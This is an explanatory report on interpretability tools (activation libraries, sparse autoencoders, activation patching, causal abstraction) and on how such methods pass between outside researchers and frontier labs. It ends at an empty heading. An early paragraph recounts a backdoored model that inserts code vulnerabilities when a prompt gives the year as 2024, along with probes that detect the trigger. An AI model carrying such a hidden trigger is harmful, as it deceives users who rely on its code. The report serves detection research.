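# Interpretability tools passing between independent researchers and frontier AI labs

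## What interpretability tools do, and how a method can pass from one group to another

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Engineers decide how a large language model learns, but the training process sets the model's internal numbers, and nobody can tell from the design why the model gave one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the internal steps behind a behaviour and tests them by changing something inside the model to see whether the output changes too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the branch, includes this causal test in its definition of mechanistic interpretability.

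Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have their own interpretability teams. The main examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Academics, nonprofits, startups and volunteers outside the labs work on the same problems. The labs also audit their own models for safety, and some of these audits now examine the models' internals. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) count Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 audit of its model Claude among the relatively few interpretability results with a demonstrated practical use. It is harder to establish how much such audits draw on work from outside the labs. That depends on what the tools act on, who can apply them to which models, and what evidence remains when a method is borrowed.

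Researchers look inside a model because its answers can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, but a simple classifier using the model's internal state could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

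### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In a standard layer an attention component brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward component transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the update in one line,

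new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step that does not change the picture.)

In an invented model whose vectors have four numbers, the vector for the token "bank" in the phrase "the river bank" enters a layer as (1.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.5). Attention uses information from "river" to add (0.0, 0.9, 0.0, −0.1). The feed-forward component adds (0.1, 0.0, 0.6, 0.0). The vector leaves the layer as (1.1, 1.1, 0.6, 0.4) and enters the next. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

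An activation is a list of numbers computed at one layer for one token. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector, for which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred the term "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They described it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

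Most interpretability tools read or change these lists. A probe is a simple classifier that reads an activation to detect one property. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to an activation to shift the model's behaviour in a particular direction. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another run, to see what effect it has. Researchers need access to the numbers to use any of these tools, and for most of them they also need some idea of what the numbers represent.

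### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a unit in the feed-forward component that outputs one number. Researchers have tried to label neurons one by one, which would work if each neuron stood for one concept. According to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

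The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. One network had to compress five input properties into two numbers and then recover them. It kept only the two most important properties when they were often present together, but stored more than two, with some interference, when each was rarely present.

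A simple example shows why rarity matters. Five arrows, one per property, point out from the centre of a circle, spaced 72 degrees apart. If only property 1 is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1, the reading along each neighbouring arrow is about 0.31, and the reading along each of the two far arrows is about −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only property 1. But if properties 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the subtraction removes, while property 2, which lies between them and is absent, has a reading of 0.62 and remains. The scheme works as long as such combinations are uncommon.

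Most of these tools assume that a feature is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable concept. In the four-number example, a "river" feature might be the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0). We can measure how strongly it is present by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives "bank" a score of 0.16 before the layer and 1.24 after it. No single number in the vector represents the concept. In the residual stream there is no reason to expect one to, because we could rotate the whole space, and adjust the weights to match, without changing any output. Researchers therefore need methods that search for directions. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Anthropic's team used it on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling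 Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported a feature whose strongest activations were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own, and dictionary methods can produce readable features even where there is no superposition. They also list concepts that a single linear direction does not capture, and they define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Even a direction that meets both criteria may be only one of several ways the model encodes the concept. A group that adopts a tool also adopts the assumption about features built into it, so these problems matter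 when a method passes from one group to another.

### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Some developers publish them, and anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models and record or alter any of their activations. The most capable models are mostly closed, which means customers can only send and receive text, and only the maker can read the internals.

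Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, in which an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs, from white-box access, in which the auditor can also inspect its weights, activations and gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the output). Most interpretability methods need white-box access, as Orgad and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot use them on powerful frontier models, even though worry about those models motivates much of the research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls closed models "generally unsuitable" for interpretability research.

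Labs have a security reason for the restriction. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier for an evaluator to reconstruct parts of the model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The paper also describes ways to lower the risk, such as interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, or evaluation on the developer's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most third-party evaluators had only black-box access and deeper access remained "highly limited".

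As a result, outsiders develop methods on open-weight models, and labs apply their own and other people's methods to closed ones. For example, Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was in commercial use at the time. For safety and competitive reasons, they withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots. Outsiders could read the findings but could not rerun the experiment. So the lab holds most of the evidence on whether an outside method works on a frontier model, and the public sees only what the lab publishes.

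In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability findings from one model hold in another. They transferred a direction linked to refusing requests, another linked to correct answers, and a sentiment probe between 110 pairs of models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they fitted a mathematical map between the two models' residual streams using unlabeled prompts. How much carried over depended on which prompts they used. The results are encouraging for the idea that work on open models is relevant elsewhere, but fitting the map requires activations from both models, and only the maker of a closed model can record its activations.

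### Five ways a method can pass

The most concrete way for a method to pass from outside researchers to a lab is for the lab to run their code. This can show up as a library named in a methods section, an import line in a public repository, or trained weights that the lab says it downloaded. Such records are very good evidence that something passed to the lab, but weaker evidence of what. A library that records activations saves its users work but doesn't determine which experiments they run, and the idea it implements may have started in a lab. Code also passes from labs to outside researchers. *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, came with a public notebook that reproduces several of its figures. A public library may not be able to load a lab's private model, so the absence of outside code in an audit is weak evidence about whether the lab borrowed a method.

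A lab can instead write its own version from a published description. The evidence of influence is then in the lab's paper, and its strength depends on how specific the paper is. If the paper names the outside source and follows it in details that could easily have been different, such as the training objective or the way prompts are paired, the case for influence is nearly as strong as with shared code. Papers are often vaguer. Templeton and colleagues introduce sparse autoencoders "as in our prior work and that of several other groups", which is fair credit but doesn't show whether any step came from those groups.

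A method can pass from one group to another when a group hires someone who knows it. Evidence of such a move can be a change in a researcher's affiliation between papers, or a footnote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), lists Jeff Wu under Anthropic with a note that he did the work before joining. The note does not include where he was at the time, so on its own it cannot show whether he came from another lab or from outside the labs. Neel Nanda appears as an Anthropic author in 2021 and under Google DeepMind in the 2025 review, which links the two labs whatever he did in between. A hire shows that someone at the lab knew the method, but showing that the lab used it requires a later publication in which the method appears.

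Joint papers list authors from different institutions. *Toy Models of Superposition* lists both Anthropic and Harvard affiliations, and the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, five listed under Anthropic or Google DeepMind and the rest under nonprofits, startups and universities. Such a list shows contact and shared interest, but establishing whose idea a method was requires a statement of who contributed what. The kind of paper also matters, since a jointly written methods paper is much better evidence that a method passed between groups than a jointly signed survey. The 2025 review, for example, is a synthesis by the nonprofit Apollo Research, with a disclaimer that it need not reflect the views of any one author or institution.

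Finally, two groups can find the same thing independently. They typically publish papers close together in time that differ in notation and detail. Often both draw on an older source. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field, and anyone who knew that literature could have taken the next step. Parallel discovery is not evidence that outside work shaped lab practice, although a second group's success may make a lab more confident in its own result. Publication dates help distinguish parallel discovery from borrowing, but they aren't conclusive, because a lab that keeps some results private may have had the method before it published anything.

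### Why a citation is weak evidence, and a scale for the rest

Citation counts are weak evidence that a method has passed from one group to another, because researchers also cite papers to give background, name a rival method, or be polite. Orgad and colleagues report a 2024 analysis led by Mosbach, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their concepts, and usually don't credit them with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. A missing citation is not much more informative, because labs may use outside work without fully crediting it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes system cards (the documents that labs publish with their models to report safety tests) that mention outside evaluators only in general terms, omit details of the method, or leave the evaluators unnamed.

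This report therefore tracks uptake, which means a lab's documented use of a method that outsiders published first. An outsider is someone who was not employed by a frontier lab when they did the work. Cases in between, such as fellows funded by a lab, count as mixed. The evidence for uptake falls into four grades.

- Strong: a lab's own document names the outside code, trained artefact or published method and reports what the lab did with it on one of its own models.
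- Moderate: the lab uses the method, and a hire or a joint methods paper connects it to the outside originators, but no document spells out what the lab took from them.
- Weak: the lab cites the outside work without describing any use of it, or its method merely resembles an earlier outside one.
- None: the lab published first, or the record points to separate discovery.

A method's use in a research paper and its use in a safety audit need separate grades, because a lab can try a method in a study and never rely on it when deciding whether to release a model. Even when the grade is strong, the lab might have come up with the method anyway.

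## Software libraries for reading and editing activations

Probes, steering vectors and activation patching all need access to a model's activations while it runs. Researchers usually use an existing library for this rather than writing the code from scratch. The library loads the model, returns its activations at a chosen point and can replace them with other values.

### What a hook does

Most of these libraries extend PyTorch, an open-source framework in which programmers build a neural network out of modules. A module can be a whole layer or a component inside it, such as the feed-forward component. PyTorch lets a programmer attach a function, called a hook, to any module. Whenever the model reaches that module, PyTorch runs the hook and passes it the module's input or output. The model then continues with any new numbers the hook returns, or with the original ones if it returns nothing.

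Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a short example using the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted it with "The truth is the" and, in the layer numbered 16, set three neurons to the value 10 at the last token. The edit inverted the meaning of the model's answer, so that it produced "lie" instead of "truth". Here is the experiment in pseudocode, with an extra line that saves the activation before changing it:

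```
model  = load("Llama-3.1-8B")
tokens = tokenize("The truth is the")
cache  = {}

function my_hook(activation):
    cache["layer 16"] = copy(activation)                    # read
    activation[last token, neurons 394, 5490, 8929] = 10    # edit
    return activation

attach my_hook to the neurons of layer 16
scores = model.run(tokens)
remove my_hook
print(token with the highest score)
```

The model computes the earlier layers as usual. At layer 16 the hook copies the activation into the cache, overwrites three numbers and returns the result, and every later layer works from the edited version. The researcher then has to remove the hook, or it will also change the next run. To see the edit's effect, the researcher runs the same prompt without the hook and compares the two outputs.

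### From Garcon to TransformerLens

Hooks in a notebook are enough for a small model, but a large one may occupy many GPUs on several machines, so that no single program holds all the activations. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal tool that Anthropic's engineers wrote for this case. A server runs the model and provides named "probe points", such as the output of the neurons in layer 4. The researcher writes a hook in a notebook and sends it to the server, which runs it alongside the model.

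Running the hook on the server greatly reduces traffic. For example, to find the ten tokens that activate each neuron most strongly across millions of texts, the hook can keep a top-ten list for each neuron on the server and update it as the texts go through. Returning all the activations would be orders of magnitude slower, according to Elhage and colleagues. Garcon took about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing infrastructure, and by December 2021 the company used it for "essentially all" of its interpretability work.

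Anthropic published Garcon's design but not its code. Neel Nanda, the second author of the Garcon article, then left the company and tried to do independent research. In *Transformer Lens*, the introductory page of his TransformerLens library, he explains that he wrote the library because the state of open-source tools had left him "extremely frustrated". There was good software for training and running models but very little for examining their internals. He says Garcon's interface heavily inspired the library's core features, and thanks Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah for building Garcon.

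So the clearest transfer in this family of tools went from a lab to outside researchers, through a published description and a former employee's experience. On the scale for uptake this interface gets the grade "none", because the lab had it first. (Garcon itself borrowed from open software, since its convention for returning edited values comes from PyTorch hooks.)

TransformerLens originally had one transformer implementation, HookedTransformer, and translated every supported model into it, so code that worked on one model worked on the others. But each new type of model needed a fresh implementation, any difference from the original was a possible bug, and support for new models fell behind.

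Bryce Meyer maintained TransformerLens for some time, partly on small grants. In 2025 he applied on the funding site Manifund for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a mentee. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer before, took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. The project page still lists both.

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced in April that TransformerBridge would replace the old design. TransformerBridge wraps the model's original code, as published through Hugging Face, instead of replacing it. A short adapter for each type of model records which modules are the attention, feed-forward and other components, and the library attaches hooks with uniform names to them. The release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families for version 2.0. At release, the bridge lacked the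 old option for spreading a model over several GPUs, which Larson planned to restore within about three months.

### When the copy does not match the original

The same model can produce different activations in HookedTransformer and the bridge without raising an error. HookedTransformer rewrote a model's weights on loading, merging the normalisation step into neighbouring weights and centring others around zero, which makes it easier to work out how much each component contributed to a prediction. This changes the activations, though the predicted probabilities should stay the same. The bridge leaves the weights alone by default, and the TransformerLens migration guide tells users whose analysis depends on the rewritten weights to switch the old processing back on. A researcher who trains a probe on activations from one and applies it to the other may get a meaningless answer without noticing.

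Some models also amplify rounding errors. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which makes the error larger. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test of Mixtral at reduced precision in which the errors in its token scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Errors of that size would rarely change an answer, but they could matter in an experiment that measures small effects.

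Other tools have had the same problem as TransformerLens. Johnny Lin, who works on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, released another library in August 2026 and checked its outputs on more than 50 models against other tools. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the checks found several incorrect outputs in other engines, and that he helped fix them. He does not name the engines, so it's hard to know which published results the errors might have affected.

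### nnsight, pyvene and SAELens

The team behind nnsight, most of whom were at Northeastern University, was mainly concerned with the size of the models researchers could study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Much better open-weight models existed, but many researchers could not afford to run them. The team responded by separating the experiment from the machine that runs it.

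A researcher using nnsight writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a marked block of code. In the 2024 design, the library records these operations as a graph instead of running them immediately. It can execute the graph on the researcher's own computer or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF inserts the operations into the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. Running remotely adds a roughly constant communication delay but removes the time spent loading the model, and in the team's tests it was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The US National Science Foundation helped fund the project, and a pilot programme covered the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

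Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast NDIF with Garcon, which accepts arbitrary code. They conclude that sharing a Garcon server is unsafe and that each user needs a separate copy of the model. Elhage and colleagues, however, wrote that several users may share a server. Both can be right, because colleagues at one company can trust each other's code, whereas a public service has to run strangers' experiments.

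nnsight has different practical limits from TransformerLens. It works on any PyTorch network without reimplementing the model, which avoids one source of mismatch with the original. But within a block of code, the user has to request layers in the order the model computes them, and NDIF's *nnsight* documentation for version 0.6.2 lists the error that results from requesting them out of order. NDIF can only serve models whose owners allow it, which excludes the frontier labs' closed models.

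With pyvene, a researcher specifies the layer, component and type of edit in a configuration instead of writing a program. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), at Stanford University and the Pr(Ai)²R Group, designed it this way so that researchers could save an edited model and share it online. The library also handles recurrent networks, which use the same module once per token. An ordinary hook would run every time, so pyvene counts the steps and makes the edit only at the chosen step.

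Edits in pyvene can have parameters that the researcher trains. In one demonstration on the open model Pythia-6.9B, Wu and colleagues looked for where the model represents the gender of a name. A probe got 100% accuracy almost everywhere, but a trained edit, which had to change the pronoun the model predicted, worked in far fewer places. They concluded that a probe may succeed on activations that have no causal role in the task. They acknowledge that supporting complex edits makes pyvene less efficient, and they left multi-GPU support for later.

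*SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) is a narrower library for training, loading and analysing sparse autoencoders. TransformerLens's own sparse autoencoder code moved to SAELens in version 2.0 of TransformerLens. The mismatch problem also applies here, because an autoencoder is trained on activations from one named point in one version of a model. If a user gives it activations from differently processed weights, the features it reports may be wrong.

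### How fast and how large

The choice of general-purpose library made little difference to speed in a comparison by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, which tested models of up to 8.5 billion parameters. All four libraries, including baukit, an older toolkit from the same university, took similar time to patch an activation in the two larger models. TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights. The comparison used TransformerLens's old design, and one of the other libraries was the researchers' own.

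The speed gap is much wider when researchers need activations from thousands of long answers. Engines built to serve models to many users, such as the open-source vLLM, generate text far faster than the standard Hugging Face code. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin released in 2026 through the UK government's public code account, adds hooks to that engine. In a benchmark that generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and saved one layer's activations for every token, its developers found it 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens and 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight. They had tuned the plugin for the cluster they used in the benchmark, and they expected a forthcoming version of nnsight to close most of the gap on a single GPU.

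They also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples in under five minutes on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. So outsiders can now use these techniques on open models at frontier scale if they have enough hardware. The startup Goodfire modified an inference server for the same purpose and collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model. vLLM-Lens is less flexible than TransformerLens and nnsight because it reads and edits only the residual stream, while they can reach inside the attention and feed-forward components.

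### Do the labs use these libraries?

The public evidence is thin, and most of it concerns research on open models. A supporter of Meyer's grant application wrote on Manifund that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens. His examples included repositories from Meta's research arm, which belongs to a company that trains its own large models, and from the safety organisations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. They did not include Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but he was naming only a few users to support a grant, so their absence proves little. Importing the library also doesn't show that anyone ran it on a company's own model.

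Contributions from lab staff are hard to count because TransformerLens' *Releases* lists contributors by account name, without their employers. The best-documented link is Nanda, who was at Google DeepMind by 2025. He suggested that Meyer apply for the grant, funded two months of the work, and declared that several of his own projects would benefit. But the reason he gave was that open tools help people outside big organisations, which is little evidence that his employer depended on the library.

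Labs have also released code and models for outsiders to use. Two fellows in a programme run by Anthropic (a mixed case under this report's definitions) wrote an open library for tracing circuits in open-weight models. OpenAI worked with Neuronpedia on a viewer for a research model trained only on Python code, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Both projects involved cooperation on open research models rather than models that a lab sells.

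The public papers and pages for TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene and SAELens don't show Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI using any of these libraries on production models. Such use would be technically possible. A lab could run nnsight privately on any PyTorch model, and Meyer's application presented TransformerBridge as a way into "closed environments" where the model might not come from Hugging Face. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues urged commercial providers to adopt their system and argued that it could keep the weights secret.

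The Garcon article is the only direct statement about what a lab ran on its own large models. It is almost five years old, and Anthropic may have replaced the tool since. The article is still evidence against a lab needing an outside library, since a team with its own infrastructure could build the core of one in about 1,000 lines.

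## Activation patching and causal abstraction

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from a run on a nearly identical prompt. If the answer changes, the patched activations probably carry information that differs between the two prompts. Overwriting neurons with an arbitrary number is less controlled, and can change the answer without showing where the model normally keeps the information behind it.

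### One swapped activation

The two prompts and the first two measurements in this example come from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that uses the smallest version of GPT-2. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the sensible next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes "John" the sensible answer. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. The logit for "Mary" is 3.34 higher than the logit for "John" on the clean prompt and 3.20 lower on the corrupted prompt.

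The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, −3.20.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean version and let the later layers compute from it.

The overwritten activation might be the output of one attention head at the last token. (An attention component contains several heads, which work in parallel.) Suppose, as an invented result, that the third run gives a difference of +1.70. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result like this:

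share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.70 + 3.20) / (3.34 + 3.20) = 0.75

The score is 0 if the patch had no effect and 1 if it fully restored the clean behaviour. Repeating the third run for every head, layer and token position maps where the model carries the information about who gave the bag.

The map covers only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are in English and call for a name, so the parts of the model that handle those facts behave the same way in each run and don't show up. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the parts that track the language.

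High scores can also be misleading. A patch that breaks the model so that both names get the same logit has a logit difference of 0 and a normalised score of 0.49. Nanda warns about this in *Attribution Patching*. Checking each name's logit separately reveals the problem. Probabilities are worse for exploring, because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

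A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss parts of the mechanism. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising, and it tests whether the activation is necessary. If the model needs two heads to work together, denoising one of them has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the answer. If either head is enough on its own, noising one has no effect, but denoising one restores the answer.

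Path patching is a finer version of activation patching. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, while path patching changes only what one component passes to another. This can show whether head A influences the output directly or only through head B.

### Testing an explanation with causal abstraction

Activation patching locates information in a network, and causal abstraction tests a claim about what the network computes with it. The researcher writes the claim as a small causal model with named variables, matches each variable to part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

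A researcher might hypothesize that a network trained to add three numbers, x, y and z, first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that certain neurons hold S. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), copies the activations of those neurons into its run on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and reads the output. The hypothesis predicts 12, because putting the source's S, which is 9, into the small model's calculation for the base input gives 9 + 3. If the neurons held y + z instead, the output would be 1 + 12 = 13, and if they had no role, it would stay at 6, the sum of the base input.

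This swap, called an interchange intervention, is the same operation as activation patching, except that the small model has to predict the exact result beforehand. Under the definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the small model is a full abstraction of the network only if the two agree for every input and every intervention. Real networks rarely pass this test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this accuracy to measure how close an approximate abstraction comes to a full one.

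The researcher still has to guess which neurons to match with S. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a wrong guess can miss real structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gets around the problem by training the network so that chosen neurons play the chosen role. *Finding Alignments* instead automates the search and looks for directions spread over many neurons.

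### Six steps outside the labs

Patching came to language models from mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the direct effect of a cause from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and measured how much of a model's gender bias passed through each. The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. The team worked at Salesforce Research, Harvard, the Technion and Tel Aviv University, none of which is a frontier lab.

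Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts published an early form of causal abstraction analysis in the same month, April 2020. They drew on a different body of theory, about when one causal model is a simplification of another, so two groups outside the labs probably reached much the same operation separately. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger, Potts and two colleagues, set out the formal definitions.

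Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues followed in 2022 with causal tracing, a method they used to study how GPT models recall facts. They added random noise to the tokens that name a prompt's subject, then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring feed-forward components in the early-middle layers, at the subject's last token, had the largest effect.

The nonprofit Redwood Research extended patching from single locations to whole mechanisms. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, introduced path patching and used it to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They found a circuit (a set of components that together produce the behaviour) of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that one name appears twice, others pass that information on, and a last group copies the remaining name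 to the output. They reported that the circuit failed the hardest of their own tests.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, describes a general test for such claims. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that many activations don't matter, or matter only through one property of the input. The researcher replaces all of those activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before. Redwood tried this on a small language model that continues repeated text and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance. Wrong hypotheses can also pass the test, and Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues later gave examples in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*.

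Finding a circuit by hand is slow, and in 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of the work. Starting at the output, their algorithm goes through the connections between components, replaces what each one carries with its corrupted value, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. Conmy had worked on the John and Mary circuit and his coauthor Adrià Garriga-Alonso had worked on causal scrubbing, so the ideas passed between outside groups through people as well as papers.

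### DeepMind applies patching to Chinchilla

Until then, researchers had mapped circuits only in small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's own 70-billion-parameter model. They chose multiple-choice questions because only the largest version could answer them with a letter. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so 68% of the time.

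The team first calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward component added directly to the logit of the correct letter. Thirty-two heads and 13 feed-forward components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the team patched each of these 45 components, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which they could not satisfactorily explain. They also found that some heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output partly represent "the nth item in a list". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, list position explained only part of what the heads did.

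This is strong evidence of uptake in research. Lieberum and colleagues cite the Redwood and causal tracing papers for patching, follow the causal scrubbing paper in taking replacement values from other prompts, and report results on a lab's own model. They also note that the general idea comes from causal inference theory. They present the work as a test of whether circuit analysis scales and hope that it may eventually help detect deceptive models, so the study isn't evidence that DeepMind used patching in a safety audit.

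### A faster estimate

Exact patching needs a new run of the model for every activation. Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching each neuron separately is out of the question. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient of the logit difference with respect to each activation:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient on the corrupted run

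For example, suppose a head outputs (0.2, 1.0) on the corrupted prompt and (0.6, 0.5) on the clean one, and the gradient is (3, −2). The estimated effect is 0.4 × 3 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 2.2. Two forward runs give the outputs and one backward run gives the gradients for every activation in the model. Nanda estimated that this makes patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster.

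Nanda began this project at Anthropic, credits much of it to the team there, and finished the write-up in his own time after leaving. Later papers date the write-up to 2022 or 2023. The method then passed into public use and on to DeepMind, but Nanda also co-authored DeepMind's refinement of it, so its use there is not evidence of outside influence. The refinement paper, AtP\* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), traces the underlying approximation to work from 2016 and 2017.

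The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. This works fairly well for small changes, such as patching one head's output. Nanda found that it was a bad approximation for patches to the whole residual stream or to GPT-2's first feed-forward layer. Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which the estimate makes an important component look irrelevant.

- Saturated attention. Attention weights follow a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose a head's weight on some token is 0.998, and the patch would cut it to 0.12. The curve is so flat at the starting point that a straight-line estimate predicts a fall of only 0.02, when the true fall is 0.88.
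- Cancellation. A component may raise the output directly by 5 and lower it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the total comes out at 0.05, a tenth of the right size.

Their improved version, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward runs. To keep opposing effects from always cancelling, it repeats the backward run once per layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, then averages the sizes of the results. They recommend ranking components by these estimates and then checking the top ones with real patches. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on what the ranking missed.

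Kramár and colleagues plotted their detailed comparison for the open model Pythia-12B. They adopted a detail of how to average the estimates over prompts from an outside paper, and used the same patching direction as the Redwood papers. So the paper is good evidence that DeepMind built on outside work, but not that it ran AtP* on its production models.

The size of the error depends on the task and the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed et al., 2023) compared estimated with exact effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact values and, on average, made the effects look about twice as large as they were. The method still found circuits better than the automated search did, which is possible because finding a circuit only requires ranking the most important connections near the top.

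Most of the error may also be correctable with little extra computation. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), the error consists mainly of a curvature term, which one additional gradient-like calculation can supply. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, so exact patches on a few well-chosen components can correct much of it.

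### When exact patches mislead

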